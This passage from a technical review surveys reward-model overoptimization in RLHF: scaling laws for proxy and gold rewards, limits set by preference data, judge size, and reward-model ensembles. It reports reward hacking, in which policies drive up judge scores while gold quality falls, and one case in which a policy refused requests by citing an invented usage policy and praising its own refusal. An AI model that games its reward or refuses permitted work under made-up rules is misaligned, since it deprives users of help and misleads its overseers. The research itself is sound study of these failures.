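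The second-order version can be very inaccurate when the scores are far from Gaussian. In the earlier comparison of the three rules, response B had scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7, and its uncertainty-weighted score of −0.68 was lower than any member's score. With the matching value $\beta=1$, the exact robust formula gives 1.22 and the exact Bayesian formula gives 5.40. The robust formula discounts the single high score, but in the second-order version that score increases the variance penalty so much that the result falls below the four low scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* nonetheless recommends the second-order version for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of the distribution.

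None of these formulas corrects shared error, because all of them take $p$ as given. If $p$ is Gaussian with the members' true mean and variance and $\beta=1$, the overrated response (gold reward 0, $b=2$, $\tau=0.5$) scores 1.875 under the robust formula and 2.125 under the Bayesian one. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.0625 would bring the robust score down to the correct value of 0, but would also lower the accurately scored response from 1 to −1. Tuning $\lambda$ can compensate for a variance that is too small by the same factor everywhere, but not for one that understates the error more for some responses than for others, as the forecast spread did in Gallant and Wilson's rivers.

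## Experiments on reward-model size with a gold reward model

A larger reward model can remove capacity error but not data error, and we can't determine from theory how much of the shared error comes from each. To find out directly, we can train reward models of several sizes on the same labels, optimize against each one, and track the gold reward. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 with GPT-3 models, and several later experiments follow their design.

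### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. They also trained two smaller proxies but dropped them because their accuracy was close to chance. Their PPO runs had no KL penalty. In their tests, a penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, because it raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the gold reward.

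One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten responses, "A sponge" had the highest score from a 12-million-parameter proxy (0.23), and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 responses, the one with the highest proxy score (0.90) was a sentence about tornadoes, but its gold score was −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores are this erratic on single prompts, and they form a regular curve only when averaged over many prompts.

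To describe the averages, Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL divergence, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The gold reward, measured from the initial policy's average, followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-n sampling and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast optimization pays off at first and $\beta$ how strongly it backfires later.

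Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The formula predicted the gold scores in this extended range well. They tested the reinforcement learning formula less strictly, by fitting it to the early part of each run and extrapolating. This second formula can't hold right at the start of training, because its slope at $d=0$ is infinite, but a version with a finite slope extrapolated worse.

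### Where the gold reward peaks

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward is $\alpha-2\beta d$. Setting it to zero gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(One figure caption in the paper labels $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, and so

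$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

With the made-up values $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at $d=2$, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples, with a gain of 0.8. By $d=4$ the gain has fallen to zero. If a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ by a fifth, to 0.16, and leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, the peak gain rises to 1.0 and moves to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. A developer who stops at 150 samples gets a gain of 0.96 with the larger model, which is most of the improvement from 0.8 to 1.0.

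Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to $\beta$ because the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ appears in an exponent. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from 7.4 to 20 nats.

$\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every size, so in the formula a larger proxy helps only by lowering $\beta$, which slows the loss of gold reward from over-optimization. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ varied with size as well. The trends were roughly logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in parameters changing a coefficient by about the same amount.

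### What the fits imply about the gap

A formula for gold reward describes only half of the proxy–gold gap. When Gao and colleagues fitted the same formulas to the proxy scores, the best-of-n fits had a much lower $\beta$: the proxy reward bends very little and keeps climbing roughly in proportion to $d$. If we write $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$ for the proxy's coefficients, the gap under best-of-n is

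$$(\alpha_p-\alpha)\,d + (\beta-\beta_p)\,d^2.$$

The linear term applies from the start of optimization, and the quadratic term dominates later. Gao and colleagues connect the linear term with the noise that any selection picks up. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise with a quarter of the gold reward's variance, then 80% of any gain in proxy reward is real and 20% is selected noise. Such noise slows the rise in gold reward but can't make it fall. They therefore attribute the fall, and most of $\beta$, to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and they interpret the decline of $\beta$ with size as a sign that larger reward models are more robust to such responses. This is reasonable, though they didn't directly measure how much the responses differed from the training data.

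The researchers trust their fits for the proxy reward less than those for the gold reward, with good reason. For best-of-n, the proxy reward looked linear in $d$, but a straight line fitted badly because the true curve is slightly concave. For both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, curves fitted at low KL divergence systematically underestimated the proxy reward at higher KL divergence. If a developer computed the gap between proxy and gold reward from the fitted formulas instead of the measured curves, it would therefore be too small where optimization is heaviest, which is where the developer would most want to know it.

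Comparisons of the gap across reward-model sizes also make sense only at a stated KL divergence and next to the gold reward. Suppose that in the example above the proxy reward grows as exactly $1.0\times d$ for both reward models. At 4 nats the gap is 1.2 for the smaller one and 1.04 for the larger. But if the developer optimizes against each until its gold reward peaks, the larger one has the bigger gap, 1.5 against 1.2, along with the higher gold reward. This is because gold reward peaks later with a better reward model, and more optimization widens the gap. A proxy that gives every response the same score has no gap, but it is useless.

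### Data and policy size in the same experiments

With the proxy held at 12 million parameters, training on more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, although $\alpha$ and $\beta$ followed less regular trends than they did with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed near chance, and larger ones didn't need noticeably less data to do better. (Gao and colleagues note that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this.) Above that threshold, larger models generally improved faster with each added comparison. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

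This suggests that increasing size and adding data might have the same effect. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their parameter counts and how many comparisons they were trained on. They found weak evidence for the guess, but a later experiment, described below, counts against extending it to other kinds of reward model.

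Policy size mattered much less, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold reward. For both policies, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

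Gao and colleagues left the role of data without a clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They write $K$ for the largest KL divergence that the policy may use, but since $K$ already stands for ensemble size here, we'll call that budget $\kappa$. With $M$ comparisons, their law for the achievable gain in gold reward is

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ \kappa\}}.$$

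While $\kappa$ is below $\log M$, the gain grows like $\sqrt{\kappa}$, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once $\kappa$ passes $\log M$, the data can't support further improvement. Doubling the number of comparisons, $M$, therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra optimization. In best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to $\log n-1$, so $n$ should grow in proportion to $M$.

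The theory behind the law treats responses as lottery tickets. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy sees the comparisons and the list of suitable responses, then picks one. Aouad and colleagues prove that its expected gain over a policy that knows nothing about rewards is at most

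$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\kappa,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, and both bounds have the form $L/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Minimizing over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2L}$. For the KL bound, $L=\kappa$, because the uninformed policy's reward is a Gaussian draw and a policy within $\kappa$ nats of it can increase the frequency of very high rewards only by a limited amount. For the data bound, $L=\log(1+2pM)$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different responses, and any response outside that set has an average expected reward, however the policy uses the data. The policy can at most find the best of the roughly $2pM$ suitable responses that annotators compared, and the expected maximum of many Gaussian draws grows only like the square root of the logarithm of their number.

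With $p=0.01$ and no limit from $\kappa$, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.6 to 4.2 standard deviations. The ceiling is the same whether the labels are perfect or follow the Bradley–Terry model with noise. Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses to construct a policy that comes within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the ceiling when both $\kappa$ and the number of relevant comparisons are large.

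The argument doesn't depend on how the proxy is fitted. The policy in the proof has access to the raw comparisons, and a reward model trained only on those comparisons can't contain more information about the gold reward than they do. The same is true of five reward models trained on the same comparisons, and of any penalty on their disagreement. Under these assumptions, ensembles and larger reward models can bring a policy closer to the ceiling, but only more comparisons can raise it.

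### The independence assumption

The whole data bound depends on the claim that a response nobody compared has an average expected reward. If this were true, real reward models would be useless, because almost every response they score is new.

Suppose each response has a visible Gaussian attribute, such as its formality, and the gold reward is either that attribute or its negative. One comparison between a formal and an informal response shows which. The reward model can then rank every response perfectly, including unseen ones, and best-of-8,192 sampling gains about 3.8 standard deviations. This is far above the 1.5 that the data bound allows with $M=1$ and $p=1$. The KL bound still holds because it doesn't rely on responses being unrelated.

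Pretraining supplies many attributes of this kind, and a larger backbone probably supplies better ones, so the theorem leaves out the main reason to expect a larger reward model to help. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalize across prompts, which partly answers this objection. But $p$ is a property of the prompts, not of the reward model, so the theory has no quantity that could change as the reward model grows.

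### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

The experiments use more recent models than Gao and colleagues had. A 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3 supplies the gold reward, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and all 300,000 comparisons, enlarging the training set by adding prompts with all 300 of their comparisons. For evaluation they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$. They repeated this with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by their proxy scores to imitate KL-penalized training. Neither best-of-$n$ nor exponential tilting changed a policy's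 weights.

For the 0.6-billion proxy, a curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3% and in proportion to $M$ only 57.1%, so the returns to data clearly diminish fast. The exact form is less certain. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of $M$, and ten trained models per fit are not always enough to tell them apart. With noiseless labels and the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better.

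Because $a$ and $b$ are free, these fits test the shape of the growth but not the ceiling. Taken literally, the theorem predicts no gain here, because none of the test responses appeared in any comparison. The gains were positive, so they came entirely from generalization. The logarithmic shape evidently holds more widely than the argument that led to it. Gold rewards within a prompt also weren't quite Gaussian. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions were skewed towards low scores.

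The study by Aouad and colleagues is strong evidence about data but weak evidence about proxy size. With noiseless labels and best-of-n, the square-root curve explained 99.2%, 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation across the three sizes. The same kind of law therefore describes all three proxies, but these percentages don't measure which size did better. Aouad and colleagues plot the peak gold reward for each size, but they don't fit a law in the number of parameters or test for differences between sizes.

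The two sets of results are compatible. If the amount of data sets a ceiling, small reward models can still fall well short of it while larger ones come closer. The peak can therefore move with proxy size even when the data stays fixed, as Gao and colleagues found with 90,000 comparisons.

### Larger judges in recent reinforcement learning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent test of reward-model size in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which graded responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict its grades. They then used each as the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt.

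Larger judges generally delayed the fall in gold reward and raised its peak, as in the 2022 work. But by the end of training, every policy showed severe reward hacking, whatever the size of its judge. Most policies eventually earned the maximum grade of 9 from the judge used to train them while their gold grade fell. A KL penalty didn't prevent the hacking. The benefit of making the judge eight times larger disappeared with enough training.

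*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) replaced the gold model with an answer key. Policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters attempted school mathematics problems, and language models judged whether their solutions were right without seeing the correct answers. These judges had no training for the task, so they aren't reward models in the usual sense. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start, then measured the share of initially rejected wrong solutions that it came to accept. The table gives that share late in training for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

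| Judge family | 1 to 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 | – | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.99 | – | 0.85 |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Size was a poor predictor across families, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did no better than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. A judge's ability to separate right from wrong solutions before training began was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.69 with the final share across twelve combinations of judge and policy.

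The accepted errors were mostly ordinary mistakes. In one solution, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it. The study is small, with two to four runs per combination, and an AI agent ran all the computations under Wang's direction. Its main advantage is that it grades solutions with an answer key, which can't share the judge's blind spots, though the grading occasionally misreads the final answer. The benefit of size here therefore doesn't come from using one neural network to check another. Wang also describes an unpublished 2025 study by Raychev and colleagues, who varied both policy and reward model between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters on creative writing and found that the reward model's size mattered most.

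Comparisons across model families are much harder to interpret. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on labels from an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Standard PPO and most of the other baselines overoptimized at all three sizes. The smallest proxy was a GPT-2 model and the other two came from different Llama-style projects, so any difference between them could be due to pretraining rather than size. *HARVE* also found uneven results across families, without any optimization. In pairs where one response had been stripped of its hedges, a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the sound version higher only 21% of the time and an 8-billion-parameter model from another family did so 40% of the time, both worse than guessing.

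### When the gold model shares the error

Liu and colleagues also trained judges that reason in writing before grading, and their results complicate this line of research. When a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge supplied the reward, the policies' gold grades kept rising throughout training, whereas a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning led to the usual collapse in gold grades. Measured by the proxy–gold gap alone, the smaller judge appeared to have solved the problem.

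When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the policy based on Llama 3.1, they found that it had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy that forbade it, and then add a note praising the refusal. The gold model gave these responses high grades, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The gap between proxy and gold scores was small because both models had the same weakness. One likely reason is that the reasoning judges had been trained on the gold model's written reasoning. Training policies against reasoning judges that had skipped this stage led to ordinary reward hacking.

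The results for these judges are also evidence against the guess that equal accuracy means equal robustness. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold model, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned without having seen the gold model's reasoning scored 85.1. Judges less than three points apart therefore led to completely different outcomes. Validation loss may still rank reward models that differ only in size and data, which is all that Gao and colleagues proposed.

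*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) optimized image and video generators against reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters, the largest used this way in these studies. It reports that larger reward models produced better images and videos. It also claims that they resist hacking, because rewards remained varied late in training, while under small reward models the outputs converged on a few high-scoring types. Varied rewards suggest that the policy hasn't collapsed, but a policy can exploit a reward model in many ways at once, so the claim about hacking remains unproven without a gold reward. The variance is also measured across outputs, not across reward models, so it doesn't show whether reward models disagree.

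### Size reduces the gap but doesn't reveal it

A larger reward model probably narrows the gap at a given amount of optimization when the model family and data are held fixed. Results from Gao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Wang all support this, with quite different models and tasks. The effect is gradual, changing the model family can outweigh it, and it didn't last in Liu and colleagues' longer runs.

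These experiments measure how the amount of error changes with reward-model size, but none tests whether a larger model provides a better warning sign of that error. Dai and colleagues tested a warning sign that doesn't depend on size. They gave the reward model a second output that predicts which words are plausible given its training data, and counted the implausible words in each response. The count rose sharply as overoptimization set in. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between responses without such words, and on 58.1% of those with them. Any reward model with a language-model backbone could have this second output. Testing whether disagreement becomes more informative with size would require ensembles built at several sizes, and testing whether stated confidence does would require measuring calibration.

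Without such a signal, a developer can't tell when optimization against a larger reward model has passed the peak gold score. The formulas put the peak at $\alpha/2\beta$ or $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, but estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires gold scores at several levels of optimization. Outside the laboratory, those scores have to come from new human judgments.

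## Experiments that optimize policies against reward-model ensembles

Disagreement among ensemble members could provide the warning signal that a larger reward model lacks. Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether ensembles help when a policy learns to maximize their scores. They kept Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large gold model labels the training data, but used open models and added noise to the labels.

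### The 2023 experiments

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The reward models, also from Pythia, had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. The initial policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. In the noisy version of the dataset, 25% of these choices were wrong. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five reward models of each size, using different seeds. These models reached 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

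They then ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU hours. They also ran PPO for 3,000 steps. The baseline was the average result of optimizing against each of the five ensemble members alone.

In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Overoptimization was hard to observe with clean labels, so the 30% gain probably came from more accurate ranking rather than from preventing a decline in the gold score. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean of the ensemble's five scores still led to overoptimization, but using the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score didn't.

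A percentage gain depends on where zero falls on the gold scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. For each prompt, Coste and colleagues checked whether the ensemble's response had a higher gold score than a single model's. With noisy labels, the mean won 57.8% of these comparisons, the worst-case rule 58.3% and the uncertainty-weighted rule 58.2%. These rates are nearly equal even though one of the rules overoptimized, possibly because a few very bad responses can pull down an average score but hardly change a win rate.

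PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which took away much of the policy's improvement. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with the 0.01 penalty, gold scores under the ensembles stayed close to their best. Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. That conclusion is too strong, because a fixed KL penalty eventually stops a policy from moving much further, whichever reward it maximizes.

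The KL values they report for PPO may not be comparable with those in other studies. They estimated KL as half the average squared log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which is close to the true value only when the policies are similar.

The variance penalty needed little tuning, since most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked. The successful values were far from the theoretical default of $1/(2\beta)$ in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. With a KL coefficient of $\beta=0.01$, that default is 50, but the runs that produced the win rates used $\lambda=0.5$. This suggests that developers should choose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately.

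### What an ensemble protects against

The five reward models of a given size differed only in seed, yet some were much easier to exploit than others, and validation loss didn't predict which. Among the 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss was not overoptimized under best-of-n, while others with lower losses were. A developer who trains one reward model therefore can't tell from its validation loss whether it is easy to exploit. Part of the ensemble's advantage may come from protection against a bad seed, since the baseline averages over good and bad seeds.

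In sample outputs, policies trained against ensembles repeated themselves less than a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model, but they still got facts wrong. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the single-model policy wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport "a major hub". The worst-case policy put Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 miles away, and the uncertainty-weighted policy put it about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is less than 20 miles south of Seattle. Reward models with 44 million parameters probably contain little information about local geography, so all five in an ensemble can fail to penalize the same mistake.

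### Three, four and five members

Coste and colleagues compared ensembles of three, four and five members. Final gold reward improved noticeably from three to four, but in most cases hardly changed from four to five. They expected diminishing returns beyond five, but did not test larger ensembles. Later papers have misreported this comparison. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, cite it as showing no gain beyond three members, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives the range of ensemble sizes as three to ten.

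Theory predicts the plateau but not the jump. If members' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, then according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* the mean of $K$ members is as accurate as the mean of

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

members with independent errors. At $\rho=0.5$, three members are worth 1.5 independent ones, four are worth 1.6, five are worth 1.67, and no number is worth more than 2. The typical error of the mean falls by 18% from one member to three, by another 3% from three to four, and by 2% from four to five.

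The jump at the fourth member therefore needs another explanation. The members varied widely in robustness, so the fourth may have been more robust than the others. This matters most for the worst-case rule, because a single member that gives a bad response a low score is enough to lower the ensemble's score. Repeating the comparison with many different sets of three and four members would show whether adding a fourth member generally produces the jump.

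These results concern final gold reward, so they don't show whether disagreement among five members tracks the gap better than disagreement among three.

### Ensembles of larger members

Ensembles kept their advantage as the reward models grew. The table gives the ensembles' win rates against single reward models of the same size, with 25% label noise.

| Size of each member | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, uncertainty-weighted | PPO, uncertainty-weighted |
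|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 63.1% |

At 1.3 billion parameters, uncertainty weighting won 73.8% of comparisons under best-of-n, and plain averaging won 72.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from averaging out individual errors, and penalizing disagreement added little. The penalty contributed more in PPO, where it added about seven or eight points to plain averaging's win rates of 50.8% at 7 million parameters and 56.2% at 1.3 billion.

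Coste and colleagues describe the gains from ensembling and from size as orthogonal, so developers can combine them. The table supports this, since ensembles helped at every size. It doesn't show that an ensemble can replace a larger model, because a 44-million-parameter ensemble never matches the performance of a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar pattern when developers collect new preference data during training. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated new responses to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model. They then optimized a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO. Their ensembles consisted of the reward models from all rounds so far, so the members differed in training data as well as seed.

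Wolf and colleagues found that with 70-million-parameter reward models, a mean ensemble of the models from all rounds did no better than the newest model alone. Training a single reward model on the data from all rounds worked best. With 160-million-parameter reward models, the mean and worst-case ensembles improved more than the other methods and came close to the single model trained on all the data by the fourth round. Ensembles thus seem to benefit from larger members, though two small sizes can't establish a trend.

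Pooling the data makes sense if the main limit is too few comparisons. Each ensemble member learns from only one round of comparisons, and averaging the members' scores doesn't recover everything a single model could learn from all the rounds together. This is a reason to try pooling several datasets before building an ensemble with one member per dataset.

### Five small models or one large one

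The obvious test for a developer with a fixed budget is to compare a small ensemble with a larger single model. Coste and colleagues come close to doing this. Their bar charts show final gold scores for all three reward-model sizes on the same axis, with the same training data and policy. The charts allow a fair comparison between five 44-million-parameter models and one 1.3-billion-parameter model for best-of-n, but not for PPO, because policies trained against the largest reward models changed more slowly and ran for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000.

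However, the study doesn't give the values of the bars or discuss this comparison. Its win rates don't help either, because the ensemble's 58% win rate against a single small model doesn't show how often it would beat a large one.

The costs are easier to work out. The computation needed to run or fine-tune a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so five members cost about as much as one model five times their size. On that basis:

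- Five 7-million-parameter models have 35 million parameters in total, slightly fewer than one 44-million-parameter model. This is the study's closest match in cost, and both ran for the same number of PPO steps.
- Five 44-million-parameter models have 220 million, so they cost about a sixth as much to run as one 1.3-billion-parameter model.
- Five 1.3-billion-parameter models have 6.5 billion, almost as many as the gold model.

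Running the ensemble of five 1.3-billion-parameter reward models takes about as much compute as running a single 6.5-billion-parameter model. Coste and colleagues didn't train a proxy of that larger size on the same noisy labels, so their experiments don't show which option works better. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the larger model would do better than a single 1.3-billion-parameter model, but not whether it would beat the ensemble.

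An ensemble of five reward models needs less pretraining than a single model five times the size, because all five can start from the same backbone. Its advantage in memory is less clear, because the five models together take up about as much memory as the larger one, though developers can place them on different machines and run them in parallel.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment in which training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about 32 A100 GPU hours and training a policy of the same size against it took about 192. At those rates, fine-tuning five reward models instead of one would raise the total from 224 hours to 352, an increase of 57%, before counting the extra compute needed to score each response five times. Using two reward models would raise the total by 14%.

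### Variance during PPO

Coste and colleagues also recorded the variance among the five 44-million-parameter ensemble members as PPO progressed. With clean labels, the variance started low. It almost tripled when the policy maximized the mean score, but rose only slightly when the objective penalized variance. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher, then grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean but only about 20% with the variance penalty ($\lambda=0.1$). Adding a small KL penalty lowered the final variance slightly further.

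When a policy optimizes the ensemble's mean reward, rising variance among the members is a plausible warning sign. The mean doesn't penalize disagreement, so growing variance suggests that the policy has moved to responses that the members score less reliably. But label noise considerably changed the starting variance, so a threshold chosen on one dataset could be exceeded constantly on another, or never. Developers would do better to track how much the variance has changed since the start of the run.

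Low variance is much weaker evidence that the reward scores are accurate when the policy was trained with a variance penalty. The policy gets more reward when the ensemble members agree, even if they share a mistake, so low variance after training mainly shows that the penalty worked. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies do move towards responses that every reward model overrates.

The PPO results support the same conclusion. Without a KL penalty, the uncertainty-weighted policy still overoptimized somewhat, even though the uncertainty penalty kept variance almost flat. The evidence that the uncertainty penalty helped comes from the gold scores, which a developer wouldn't have outside an experiment like this.

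### Members that share a backbone

Training five complete reward models becomes impractical as the models grow, so later studies tested ensembles that need less compute. Ahmed and colleagues used one shared encoder, the part of the model that turns text into an embedding, with three linear heads that each produce a score. They compared this ensemble with a full ensemble of three reward models and with ordinary PPO against a single reward model. Both ensembles used the worst-case rule. The reward models and policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion.

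Gold reward rose and then fell under the single reward model. Both ensembles avoided most of this decline and reached similar gold rewards, averaged over three seeds. The ensemble with the shared encoder took far less compute. It scored a response with one pass through the encoder instead of three passes through separate models, and it needed only one epoch of training instead of three for each of the three full models, nine in total.

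The results could be similar because a few heads provide all the diversity that matters, or because three full models fine-tuned from the same backbone aren't very diverse either. The difference in training time also complicates the comparison, since training for less time can itself make a reward model less likely to fit quirks in its data. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that about three heads may be best, because more could add noise. This tentative suggestion comes from a small study on one kind of data and applies to heads, not separately trained models.

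Zhai and colleagues used a less extreme form of sharing, giving each of five ensemble members its own low-rank adapters. Together, the adapters had 4.53% as many trainable parameters as a 350-million-parameter backbone and 1.25% as many as a 7-billion-parameter one. They save less computation when scoring responses, because adapters change the model's internal calculations and each member therefore needs its own pass through most of the network.

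To make the members differ, Zhai and colleagues stacked their $A$ matrices into one large matrix and added a training term that favors a high ratio of its nuclear norm to its Frobenius norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For two members with one unit-length row each, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. The term therefore pushes the adapters to respond to different features of the text.

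Making the adapters diverse changed how disagreement developed during training. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose quickly over the first 50 nats of KL divergence and then changed little, so it couldn't separate good policies from the overoptimized ones at roughly 50 to 100 nats. With diverse adapters, disagreement rose gradually over the whole range. This makes it a more useful indicator of how far the policy has moved, though that distance isn't quite the same as the error in the scores.

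Zhai and colleagues also report calibration errors for the reward models, but these figures are hard to trust. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the reported error fell from 0.515 with full fine-tuning to 0.485 with diverse adapters, but their formula as stated can't produce an average error above 0.5. It marks each comparison 1 if the reward model gives the preferred response a probability above 0.5, and 0 otherwise, so the difference between the mark and the probability is never more than 0.5. The accuracy figures, which don't have this problem, rose from 68.5% to 72.0%.

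The argument for penalizing ensemble disagreement as well as KL is that the KL penalty can miss responses the reward model overrates. For a single response, the KL penalty depends on the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the initial one. If both policies give a bad response a probability of one in a million, the ratio is 1 and the penalty is zero, even if the reward model greatly overrates the response. A disagreement penalty can still lower its score. Zhai and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation, measured relative to its running average, and applied the KL penalty separately.

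Zhai and colleagues isolated the effect of this penalty in a summarization task with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, 350-million-parameter reward models and a 6-billion-parameter gold model. When the policy maximized the mean score of the diverse ensemble, it overoptimized substantially. When they added the penalty, the decline in gold reward disappeared in results from four seeds. Proxy reward was also lower, as one would expect if the policy had stopped exploiting overrated responses. They acknowledge that the penalty may also have kept the policy away from unusual responses that were good.

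### Tests with 7 billion parameters or more

Recent studies often still use small reward models. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), for example, gets both its reward and its uncertainty estimate from three 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on resampled data. Few published tests of ensemble penalties use larger models, and the two most relevant ones differ too much from Coste and colleagues' comparison to confirm the size of its gains.

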